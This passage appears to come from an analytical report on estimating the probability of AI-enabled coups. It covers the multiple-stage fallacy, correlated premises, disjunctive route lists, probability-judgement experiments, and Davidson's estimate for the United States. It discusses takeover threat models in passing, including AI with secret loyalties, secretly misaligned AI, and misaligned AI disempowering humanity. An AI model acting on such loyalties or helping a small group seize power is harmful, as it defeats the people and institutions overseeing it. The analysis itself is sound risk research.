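| One plot, or the fear of one, provokes another | Raises it |

A forecaster can allow for most of these by estimating the chance of the shared conditions, then each plotter's chance of success given those conditions, and then combining the plotters. Sometimes this makes little difference. For example, if the shared condition has a 40% chance of holding, and a head of state, an executive and a group of officers would then have independent chances of success of 15%, 10% and 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10.9%. Treating their overall chances of 6%, 4% and 2% as independent would give 11.6%.

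The difference is larger if the shared condition is unlikely but makes success easy. If the condition has an 8% chance of holding, and the three plotters then have 75%, 50% and 25% chances of success, their overall chances are still 6%, 4% and 2%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 7.3%. Whether it is safe to assume independence therefore depends mainly on how likely a coup would be once the shared conditions were in place.

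## Whether the multiple-stage fallacy undermines the chain

Dependence can distort estimates within a chain as well as between routes. If several premises tend to be true together, a forecaster who judges each one separately will multiply probabilities that are too low. This problem is part of a broader criticism published in early 2016 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and errors of reasoning. He describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky thinks this method can make almost any event look improbable, and he advises against using it at all. A low estimate from the six-premise coup chain could be an example of this fallacy.

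### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver divided the contest into six stages, from the crowded early months through the primaries to the party convention. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes him explaining that he assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which gives about a 1.6% chance of surviving all six.

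By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages, and betting markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied only 25%. Yudkowsky reckons that the market price implied roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention.

Silver's reasons for doubt help explain the gap. He expected the Republican Party to go to great lengths to avoid nominating a candidate who was very unpopular and had once supported abortion rights. But if Trump won the early primaries, that would suggest the party could not or would not stop him. A forecaster estimating the last two stages should therefore have raised both probabilities.

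The example is weaker evidence against staged estimates than it first appears. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, so Trump's success doesn't prove the figure wrong. Bettors in 2016 knew how easily he had won the early stages, while a forecaster in August 2015 also had to allow for narrow wins.

Correcting only the last two stages doesn't fix the estimate, either. If those two have a combined probability of 74% and each of the first four stays at 50%, the overall probability is still only 4.6%. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter post, quotes Silver's later view that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach that range, each of the first four stages would need a probability of 61% to 67%.

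Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees with Silver's admission that he had not built a real statistical model, and argues that the data had long pointed towards Trump. If so, much of the mistake was guessing 50% when better evidence was available, which would have made a one-stage estimate inaccurate as well as a six-stage one.

### Failing to update on earlier stages

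Yudkowsky criticizes a combination of three faults, the first of which is failing to use conditional probabilities. A forecaster judging a late stage has to imagine a world where every earlier stage has happened and consider what else is probably true of that world.

The coup chain includes these four premises: a small group controls sufficiently capable AI, someone in it tries to seize power, the attempt works technically, and resistance fails. If each looks 50% likely and a forecaster simply multiplies the probabilities, the result is about 6%.

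But suppose each figure is 50% only because the forecaster doesn't know how strong the country's checks on powerful people are. The checks are equally likely to be weak, which gives each premise an 80% chance of holding, or strong, which gives each a 20% chance. If the premises are otherwise independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%, under weak checks and 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, under strong ones. The average is about 21%, more than three times the first answer.

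The chain rule also gives 21% if the forecaster updates at every step:

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Chance that checks are weak, once it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A small group has control | 50% | 80% |
| Someone tries to seize power | 68% | 94% |
| The attempt works technically | 76% | 98% |
| Resistance fails | 79% | 99.6% |

Each premise that comes true is evidence of weak checks, and weak checks make the next premise more likely. The 50% estimate for resistance failing was reasonable for someone who knew nothing else, but the chain requires the probability that resistance fails given that the earlier premises came true.

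Yudkowsky argues that even people who know the rule don't update far enough, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one would. A forecaster who moves only halfway from 50% to the correct figure at each step would get about 12%, which is better than 6% but still much too low.

The damage grows with the length of the chain. The next table keeps the same two possibilities and changes only the number of premises.

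| Premises | Multiplied at 50% each | Correct probability | Correct figure divided by the mistaken one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20.6% | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 13.1% | 8.4 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 8.4% | 21 |

Updating can also lower the later figures. If a chief executive gains control of a government's AI systems in a public fight, legislators and army officers will be on their guard. Resistance might then have a 30% chance of failing instead of 50%, and a forecaster who ignored this would overestimate the risk. For coups as a whole, the upward effect is probably larger, because weak checks make every premise more likely, while public alarm mainly affects the later ones.

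### Avoiding probabilities near 100%

People tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. Yudkowsky points out that multiplying enough stages together will then give a tiny probability for any outcome, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages. He thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this error, because they are reluctant to give 90% or 95% even when the evidence supports it.

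| Probability of each premise | Three premises | Six premises | Twelve premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

All three probabilities in the first column express confidence that a premise is true, and few people could explain why they chose 90% and not 95%. With six premises, that choice changes the final probability by 21 percentage points. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 80% can't get a final probability above 7% with twelve premises, however good the evidence.

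Dividing an outcome into stages can also exaggerate a danger if that outcome is safety. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, imagines a forecaster who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI one year at a time. If the forecaster gives each year a 99% chance of survival, which sounds cautious, the estimates imply a 63% chance that everyone dies within a hundred years.

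Forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities can even overestimate a chain's result, because they raise very low probabilities as well as lowering very high ones. Suppose three premises of a coup chain should each get 95%, and a fourth, that someone attempts a coup, should get 5%. The correct product is 4.3%, but a forecaster who softens these figures to 80% and 20% will get 10.2%. Avoiding extremes therefore lowers the estimate only if the premises really are likely. A forecaster who thinks very few leaders would attempt a coup should be as willing to write 5% as 95%.

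Some people do use figures near 100%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, written in 2026, estimates the probability of human extinction from AI by going through eleven claims, any of which would prevent extinction if true. The author still gets 42%, because he finds several of the claims barely plausible. For the total to be that high, the chance that each claim is false has to average about 92%. The figure in the title is lower because he gives 60% of the weight to professional-standard forecasters who are far less worried, not because of the number of stages.

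### Treating optional stages as required

A chain also gives too low a probability if the outcome can happen without one of its stages. Yudkowsky doubts that this mattered much in Silver's case, though he has often seen it elsewhere.

The multiple-stage fallacy matters a great deal for estimates of coup risk, because an executive coup or a secret build-up of force can succeed even if the armed forces have not deployed AI.

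Suppose there is a 40% chance that a country deploys military AI widely by some date, and that the risk of a coup is 10% if it does and 5% if it does not. The total risk is 4% plus 3%, or 7%, but a chain that includes deployment as a premise counts only the 4%. If the chain also requires a secret loyalty, and only a quarter of the coups after deployment would involve one, the estimate falls to 1%, which omits six-sevenths of the risk even if every figure is accurate.

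Harms makes the same complaint about a recent estimate of extinction risk by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. That estimate has five stages and comes to 2.6%, but it covers only AI that escapes human control. The blogger gives a separate 8% to catastrophes in which people misuse AI. He states both figures, but a reader who took the 2.6% as the whole danger would miss the larger part.

Writing the chain as a list of steps towards disaster may itself encourage low estimates. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith's report asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when it could ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. For coups, one could list what a country needs to be safe: AI that puts the law above its leaders, rivals strong enough to check one another, and people able to notice a plot.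 Forecasters who think these requirements are hard to meet may realise that they assigned too little probability to the premises of the coup chain. But a long list of safety requirements can also make the risk look too high, so it works better as a check on the chain than as a replacement for it.

### What defenders of staged estimates reply

The chain rule is a theorem of probability. If the outcome requires every stage, and each stage's probability is correctly conditioned on the earlier stages, the product is exactly right, however many stages there are. Any error must therefore be in the figures or in the claim that every stage is necessary. The faults Yudkowsky identifies are all errors of this kind, so they justify more care with the figures but not his advice to avoid the method entirely.

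Jeff Kaufman had a personal reason to reply. Yudkowsky had called his estimate of the chance that cryonics works an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. (Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them.) In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman answers point by point:

- His probabilities were already conditional. The chance that his cryonics organisation goes out of business, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed first.
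- He left out alternative routes because he knew of only one with a serious chance. He put physical revival, without scanning the brain, below 0.1%.
- He was not looking for a low number. He had chosen a threshold in advance and would have signed up if the result had been above it.

He concedes that it is very hard to update fully on imagined surprises, and counts this as a reason to trust such estimates less. He also admits that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that together they had a 75% chance of stopping the plan. Comparing a total with its parts can catch this kind of error. For example, if someone gives a 50% chance to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China, the figures can't all be right unless the two wars would always happen together.

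A reader's comment published with Yudkowsky's post shows why his concession matters. On Kaufman's figures, the chance that everything would go well up to and including the long period of storage was only about 3%. If it did all go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would change most of the later probabilities, including the chance that anyone develops the technology for revival. Kaufman's estimate had about thirty steps, and adjusting each of them in this way would be daunting.

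Kaufman's best evidence for staged estimates comes from business. Companies routinely estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the shares who complete each step, such as opening a page, choosing a product and paying. He says these estimates do much better than a single guess. However, a shop can measure how many customers pay after choosing a product, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. Nobody has data on what happens after a small group gains control of very capable AI. The success of sales forecasts is good evidence that multiplication works with measured figures, but it doesn't show that people can guess conditional figures well.

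#### How correlated judgements lower the product

Another reply is that staged estimates do tend to be too low, but mostly because the judgements behind them are correlated, not because they miss routes. Most of the plausible ways for AI to take over do pass through the premises in Carlsmith's chain. The larger problem is that one general belief can influence many of a person's figures. Someone who thinks institutions are fragile will give high figures for a small group gaining control, the plot working and resistance failing, while someone who trusts institutions will give low figures for all three. If the second person's first figure is too low, the other two probably are as well, because they rest on the same trust.

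The two-worlds calculation also applies to disagreement between people. Suppose one forecaster gives every premise 20%, a colleague gives every premise 80%, and an observer trusts them equally. The observer should put 80% of their trust in the colleague once the first premise comes true, and 94% once the second does. This holds even if the observer doesn't understand the colleague's reasons. The sceptic should make a similar adjustment when estimating the later premises, but it is hard to reason from a worldview one doesn't share.

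The evidence for this explanation is thin. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, most of the correlations between probabilities for different premises were positive, as we would expect if the explanation were right. But there were few reviewers, and the correlations were not independent, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. Even if it were real, the pattern would not prove that any particular reviewer had failed to update, because a reviewer can have good reasons for giving several premises high probabilities.

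#### A test with superforecasters

The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to estimate the probabilities of the same six premises. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports median estimates of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Their product is about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median probability that all six premises are true was 1%, about five times as high.

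Multiplying medians can create a gap like this even when every forecaster is consistent, so the gap alone doesn't show the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three forecasters consider three premises, and each gives 90% to a different premise and 10% to the other two. Each forecaster's product is 0.9%, but the median for every premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is only 0.1%. Detecting the fallacy requires comparing each forecaster's product with the same forecaster's direct estimate. Good Judgment asked the forecasters in its survey whether the two differed.

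The figures are more useful for showing where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities to the first three premises, to which Carlsmith had given 65%, 80% and 40%. Their total was lower because they put only a 5% probability on AI failures growing into the disempowerment of humanity, and were less sure than he was that this would be an existential catastrophe. An estimate as low as 5% does not suggest that they were reluctant to move away from the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks their total is too low should therefore challenge that 5%, which the staged estimate makes easy to find.

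#### Whether the name helps

Dismissing an estimate by calling it an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy" does not identify which figure is wrong, or by how much. "You gave resistance a 50% chance of succeeding after assuming that the plotters already control the army" is a much better objection, because the forecaster can answer it or change the figure.

Forecasters can't answer the objection just by calling their figures conditional. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Harms quotes, says he assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing AI with acceptable goals, and if that fails, he gives more sophisticated methods another 70%. Harms replies that stating the condition doesn't guarantee that a forecaster has updated enough. If ordinary training fails, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. If that evidence raised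 the better methods' chance of failure from 30% to 60%, the blogger's total would double from 2.6% to 5.2%. He may have already allowed for this, but the figures alone don't show whether he did.

### The coup chain, premise by premise

The premise that sufficiently capable AI exists by a given date comes first in the chain, so there are no earlier premises to update on. The risk in estimating it is excessive caution. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* notes that superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to AI achieving gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. One missed forecast doesn't justify a particular figure, but it is a reason not to choose a low one just because it sounds sober.

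The probability that a small group controls the AI depends partly on how the AI arrived. Control is more likely to be concentrated if the AI came suddenly from one project than if several companies reached it together. In an autocracy, this probability may be close to 100%. If so, a forecaster who writes 70% to seem modest will make the final estimate almost a third too low.

The estimated probability that a group would decide to attempt a coup could be too low or too high. A group that fought to gain control is more likely to want to use it than a group that received it by accident, which is a reason to choose a higher figure than for powerful people in general. But if most leaders would never attempt a coup, the right probability may be very low, and the habit of choosing middling figures would exaggerate the risk.

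Failing to update on the earlier premises is most likely to distort the estimate for technical success, because plotters tend to act when they expect to win. This is especially true if, as Davidson and colleagues describe, they use exclusive access to AI to increase their power until they can stage a coup. The earlier premises also bear on whether the AI will obey. A comment on Davidson and colleagues' announcement of their report argues that if AI seized a country on someone's instructions and then handed over the power, this would be evidence that efforts to make AI follow its users' intentions were working. Smaller successes on the way to a coup would be weaker evidence of the same kind.

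The premise that resistance fails overlaps with technical success. If a plot has already convinced the people who could stop it, little resistance may remain, and assigning this premise 50% would count much of the same obstacle twice. In a forecast of lasting rule, the estimate for the last premise also needs to account for how capable the AI has turned out to be.

Each fault therefore affects some part of the coup chain, but how much depends on how the chain is written. A long version that requires an automated military, a secret loyalty and a failure of testing is vulnerable to all of them. It leaves out other routes, it has more stages at which a cautious estimate can lower the total, and the forecaster has to update on a long series of imagined events. A very low figure from such a chain is poor evidence that coups are unlikely.

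A short chain with broad premises is much less vulnerable to the fallacy. The basic argument of Davidson and colleagues has three steps, which leaves little room for optional stages, and a reluctance to go above 90% can't lower the total by much over three steps. Correlation can still distort the estimate, but to a limited extent. In the AXRP interview, Davidson puts two steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%. Suppose he had judged them separately, and that each step really had a 70% chance in a country with weak checks and a 10% chance in one with strong checks. If both kinds of country were equally likely, the correct figure would be 25%. That error is substantial, but far smaller than the eightfold error with six premises above.

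A forecaster who wants the detail of a longer chain can check it by merging some of the premises and judging them together. Suppose the figures for a democracy are 60% for capable AI, 30% for control by a small group, 30% for an attempt, 40% for technical success and 50% for the failure of resistance. Multiplying all five gives 1.1%, and multiplying the last three gives about a one in 17 chance that a small group in control of such AI would take power. If the forecaster's direct judgement of that chance is nearer one in five, the separate figures are too low. Perhaps they should have been 40%, 60% and 80%, which would raise the total to 3.5%. Adding a premise that the armed forces have already deployed military AI, at 40%, would instead have cut the original 1.1% to 0.4%.

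## Whether a long list of routes exaggerates the risk

Someone who fears coups can make one look probable by listing many routes, just as a sceptic can make one look improbable by writing a long chain of steps. But there is also a serious argument for reasoning from long lists.

### Soares's argument and its coup version

The argument comes from the literature on AI takeover. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) puts the chance that misaligned AI will ruin humanity's future within our lifetimes at over 90%. People had told him they couldn't see how he was so sure of such a narrow outcome. He replies that most possible futures end in ruin, and that survival is the narrow outcome because it requires many separate things to go right.

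Some of these conditions concern the wider world. A leading organisation needs enough time to build AI safely, and governments must not get in its way. Others are technical, such as noticing every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation also has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without leaking its technology. If humanity needs to meet all of these conditions to survive, then failing any one of them leads to ruin (by De Morgan's rule), which is why Soares calls ruin disjunctive.

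In the coup version, a country stays safe only if every route fails. The measures against the four military routes all have to work, and courts and legislators have to hold a president to the law. If each of these five protections has an independent 95% chance of holding for a decade, there is a 77% chance that all five hold. Over three decades, that falls to 46%.

Protections can also work against each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some dangers are reasons to restrict access to powerful AI, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to widen access. For example, limiting a model with strong hacking skills to a few trusted organisations makes an attack by outsiders harder, but brings those organisations closer to exclusive access. Keeping every route closed at once may therefore be harder than closing each one separately.

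Soares did not make the coup version of the argument himself, and he leaves misuse of AI out of his 90% because he expects that people who had overcome all the other problems would be fairly reasonable. The requirement that every route stay closed is also too strong, because a route can stay open for years without a coup if nobody takes it or if whoever takes it fails. A commenter on Soares's post, titotal, objects to a similar gap in the original argument, which never states the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

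Some protections can also make up for the failure of others. Soares grants that a good enough technical solution might remove the need for good teamwork. Soldiers who refuse to serve a usurper might defeat a plot that testers had missed. Treating every protection as essential overstates the risk of a coup, just as treating an optional stage as required understates it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

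The reverse multiple-stage error is to make an outcome look likely by listing many routes and giving each a probability that is too high. The table shows the chance that at least one route succeeds, assuming the routes are independent.

| Chance of each route | 5 routes | 10 routes | 20 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 3% | 14.1% | 26.3% | 45.6% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

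With ten routes, raising the estimate for each from 1% to 3% raises the total from about one in ten to about one in four. Few people can tell 1% from 3% by intuition, since both mean "very unlikely", and nobody has a record of past AI-enabled coups to check the estimates against.

People misjudge small probabilities even when records exist. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. They estimated 183 deaths from botulism, when the true number was about two, and 564 from tornadoes, when it was 99. For diabetes they estimated 1,476, when the true number was nearly 39,000. Slovic and colleagues attribute much of this to how easily people can recall or imagine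 an event. People may therefore overestimate the risk of a coup in which a robot army surrounds a presidential palace, because it is very easy to imagine.

Estimates of small probabilities can also be too low. Participants picked the more frequent of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply about a 1% chance of being wrong, they were wrong 27% of the time.

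Many people who make a disjunctive argument list several routes and leave the impression that the total risk must be high, but give no figures. A reader then can't tell whether the argument needs a probability of 1% per route or 10%.

#### Soares's reply

Soares had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he expects critics to accuse him of the opposite mistake. He agrees that his requirements are correlated, mainly because they all depend on humanity's general competence. If humanity meets one, it is more likely to meet the others. However many requirements he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

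To see how much this matters for coups, suppose each protection a country needs has a 90% chance of holding. In one version, the protections are independent. In the other, half of all countries are so well run that every protection holds, and in the rest each protection has an 80% chance of holding.

| Protections needed | Chance of safety if independent | Chance of safety if competence varies |
|---|---|---|
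| 5 | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 50% |

In the last column, adding protections to the list soon makes almost no difference. The estimate then depends on a single judgement, the chance that a country is well run. Soares takes the same view of his own argument, saying that it could be overturned only if humanity became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

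Soares's main evidence against that is the American response to COVID-19. He says the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. Institutions have a better record against military coups, at least in established democracies, which is a reason to be less pessimistic in the coup version of the argument than Soares is in his. That reason is weaker where machines have replaced soldiers.

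### How the list changes the estimate

In an experiment first published in 1978, Slovic and colleagues tested what people do when a list is incomplete. They gave students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason caused. The full tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Two groups instead saw trees with three of the six branches missing, and they were told in the instructions that the list was probably incomplete.

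The share for "other" should have grown to cover whatever was missing, but it grew far too little. The researchers then repeated the experiment with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Who saw a shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share implied by the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
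| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics did better than the students who saw the same tree, but still missed half of what belonged under "other". Because the shares had to add up to 100, this experiment couldn't show whether a short list also lowers the total. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree did give a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start.

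One possible explanation is that readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations, that missing causes don't come to mind and that it is unclear which problems belong under which heading. They found support for those two but not for the first. For coup estimates, this suggests that warning people the list is incomplete will not help much unless they also try to think of what is missing.

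#### Separate judgements that add up to too much

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. They argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

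where s stands for support. Listing the ways something could happen generally increases its support, even though the event is the same. In one experiment, people put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

Suppose "a coup happens" has a support of 1 and "no coup happens" a support of 9, so the judged probability of a coup is 10%. If a writer describes three routes to a coup, each with a support of 1, the probability rises to 3/12, or 25%, without any new evidence. If a sceptic then describes the many ways a plot could fail, and this triples the support for "no coup" to 27, the probability falls back to 3/30, or 10%, again without any new evidence.

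Experts also do this. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each for the probability of one outcome. The average answers were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living between one and ten years
- 69% for living longer than ten years

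Exactly one of these must happen, but the answers add up to 164%. In a separate group, made up of medical students, each person judged either the chance of surviving the hospital stay or the chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People therefore don't exaggerate every chance they are asked about, but do so when there are more than two possibilities and the question leaves most of them unmentioned.

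The physicians' mistake is obvious because their answers should have added up to 100%. The probabilities of ten routes to a coup don't have to add up to any particular total, so an estimate of 3% for each can look reasonable even if it is too high. If the ten estimates were inflated in the same proportion as the physicians' answers, each should have been about 1.8%, and the combined risk about 17% instead of 26%.

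These experiments show that the description changes people's estimates, but not that a longer description makes them less accurate. In the mortality figures that Slovic and colleagues used, disease accounted for about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide. So the 73% that people reached by judging the parts was more accurate than the 58% they gave for natural causes as a whole. But the Tel Aviv physicians overestimated all four outcomes compared with the rates in the medical literature.

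A longer description doesn't always make people judge an event more likely. Later experiments found that naming untypical examples can have the opposite effect. For example, people may think death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" is less likely than death from disease. A list padded with far-fetched routes might therefore make a coup seem less plausible to someone judging the risk as a whole, but raise the total for someone who assigns each route a probability and combines them.

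### Why bets seem to show the opposite

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Both fallacies involve errors in the opposite direction, so these results seem to contradict them.

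Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people's estimates of the probability of a combined event stay too close to the probabilities of its parts. For example, drawing red once from a bag of marbles that is half red has a 50% chance. Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, has a 48% chance. Drawing red at least once in seven such draws from a bag that is 10% red has a 52% chance. The 90% makes the second gamble feel more likely to succeed than the first, and the 10% makes the third feel less likely, so someone with this bias would rank the three in the reverse of the correct order.

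Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people often make an even simpler mistake, judging "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which it can't be. Participants' answers looked more like an average of the two probabilities, and they had not misread "or" as "one but not both".

The conflict disappears once we distinguish judging the probability of a whole from calculating it from its parts. Bar-Hillel's subjects judged the compound event directly and combined the parts badly. In the two fallacies, a forecaster estimates each part separately and combines the estimates correctly, but the estimates are wrong and combining them compounds the errors.

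| | Judged as a whole | Calculated from parts judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| All of several premises hold | Tends to be too high | Too low if the figures for the premises are too low |
| At least one route succeeds | Tends to be too low | Too high if the figures for the routes are too high |

Suppose there are ten independent routes to a coup, each with a true probability of 1.5%, so the real risk of a coup is about 14%. A forecaster who thinks about "a coup by any route" stays close to those small figures and estimates 6%. Another forecaster gives each route 3% and calculates a total of about 26%. The first estimate is too low and the second too high, though neither forecaster has misunderstood what a coup would require.

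The length of the list affects readers' estimates. If a report describes only the four military routes, its readers will probably put too little under "other" for executive coups and conventional coups. They might give 6% to the four routes and 1% to everything else, even though they would have given the two missing routes 3% if the report had included them. If the report instead describes twenty routes in vivid detail, readers who give each a separate figure can easily reach a total they would never have accepted as a direct estimate.

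### Checking the estimate

Since the two methods tend to err in opposite directions, forecasters can check their estimates by using both and comparing the results. This works best if different people make the two estimates, because someone who has just calculated 26% will find it hard to ignore that number. If the direct estimate is 8%, ten equally likely routes would need a probability of only about 0.8% each to match it. The forecasters can then ask which routes are that unlikely. If they can give reasons for cutting several of them, the list was inflated; otherwise, the direct estimate was probably too low. Averaging 8% and 26% would not explain why the estimates differ.

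An explicit "other" route also helps, but the students and mechanics had one and still gave it too little. Redelmeier and colleagues found the same problem among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford who were diagnosing abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two diagnoses and "none of the above" gave the last category 50%. Doctors who saw three more diagnoses gave the same possibilities, now split between those three and "none of the above", a total of 69%. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A forecaster can therefore try to list what belongs in "other" before giving it a number. A team could also repeat the fault tree experiment by hiding half of its routes from a colleague and seeing how much the colleague gives to "other".

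The outcome in which no coup happens should be broken down in the same way. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest unpacking the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis to reduce overconfidence. For coups, that means listing the ways plots fail: the plotter loses their nerve, a colleague reports them, the AI refuses, or a rival intervenes. A report that describes ten routes to a coup and no routes to failure can lead readers to overestimate the risk.

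Finally, a forecaster can work out the chance of no coup that the total implies and ask whether it is believable. Ten independent routes at 3% each over a decade imply a 74% chance of no coup. If thirty similar democracies faced that risk, about eight would have an AI-enabled coup within ten years. Svolik's figure of 1 in 200 a year for established democracies comes to about 5% over a decade, but it covers only military coups. A forecaster might have good reasons to think that AI multiplies the danger by five, but should be able to state them. The five-premise chain that includes military deployment came to 0.4%, which implies one coup among 250 such countries. A forecaster who finds that too reassuring should look for a missing route.

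A forecaster who finds the overall probability hard to believe should recheck the individual routes, and change the total only if they can justify changing a route's probability. Disbelief alone is not enough, because it is itself a judgement of the overall probability, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen.

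## How the choice of structure moves the estimate

Davidson explained how he arrived at 10% for the United States, so others can rebuild the estimate with a different structure and see how much it changes. They can also compare it with coup statistics and expert forecasts that do not divide the event into steps.

### Davidson's 10%

On AXRP in August 2025, Davidson gave his 10% estimate with the qualifier "if I had to pluck a number" and added that his figure for AI takeover was about the same. He broke the number into steps only after the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why it wasn't higher or lower.

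He thought four developments were fairly likely: few companies with superintelligent AI, concentrated control over it, weak checks on chief executives, and executives who seek a little more influence. As an example of the last, he said Elon Musk was already changing the prompts of the chatbot Grok so that it would promote political views Musk liked. He did not want to go above 50% for the two less certain steps (the decision to do something egregious and technical success) and settled on 40% for each. He then suggested that the company and executive routes should perhaps be added together.

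### The same figures in four structures

These calculations are an illustration, not Davidson's own. Two steps at 40% each have a joint probability of 16%. For the total to be 10%, the four likely developments must have a joint probability of 62.5% (10% divided by 16%). That is about 89% for each one given those before it, which fits his description of them as fairly likely. The 62.5% must also include the chance that superintelligent AI arrives in the period he had in mind, which he did not specify.

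If the executive route has the same figures, with 62.5% for the likely developments and 40% for each of the two uncertain steps, then each route has a 10% chance. The total chance depends on what the routes share.

| What the two routes share | Calculation | Chance of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.9² | 19% |
| The likely developments | 62.5% × (1 − 0.84²) | 18.4% |
| The likely developments and one 40% step | 62.5% × 40% × (1 − 0.6²) | 16% |
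| Everything | 62.5% × 40% × 40% | 10% |

The first and last rows are both unrealistic. Both routes need very capable AI controlled by a few people, so they share most of the likely developments. But a president makes the decision in one route and a chief executive makes it in the other, and one may refuse what the other would do.

The two routes share some technical obstacles. Davidson says a plotter would need to be confident that the AI was not secretly misaligned, which applies to a president as much as to an executive. But an executive would also have to hide the AI's loyalty from military inspectors, while a president could demand obedience openly. Davidson thinks current law might allow the armed forces to program robots to follow the commander-in-chief. If the individual figures are right, the total is therefore probably between 16% and 18.4%.

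Those figures matter at least as much as the structure. If the president's plan has a 60% chance of working technically instead of 40%, because it needs less secrecy, the total rises from 18.4% to 22.6%. That four-point rise is larger than the difference between routes that share nothing and routes that share a whole 40% step. If all the uncertain steps rise from 40% to 50%, the most Davidson would allow, the total rises from 18.4% to 27.3%, about as much as it rose when the second route was added.

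#### What the 10% already included

Davidson gave the 10% estimate when asked about any AI-enabled coup in the United States, but his explanation was mostly about company executives. It is therefore unclear whether adding the executive route corrects an omission or counts the same risk twice.

If the 10% covers only the company route, the total is about 18%, as in the second row of the table. If it covers the whole risk, the total is still 10%, and each route must be less likely than he said. If the routes share the likely developments, each has a chance of about 5.2%, which requires the two uncertain steps to have a probability of about 29% each.

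The number came before the steps in the conversation, which slightly favours the second reading, but his closing remark favours the first. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by writing down which routes a number covers before explaining it.

### Spreading the risk over time

Davidson gave no date, and the yearly risk implied by 10% depends heavily on the period. At a constant rate, it is about 1.05% a year over ten years, 0.35% over thirty, and 0.14% over seventy-five.

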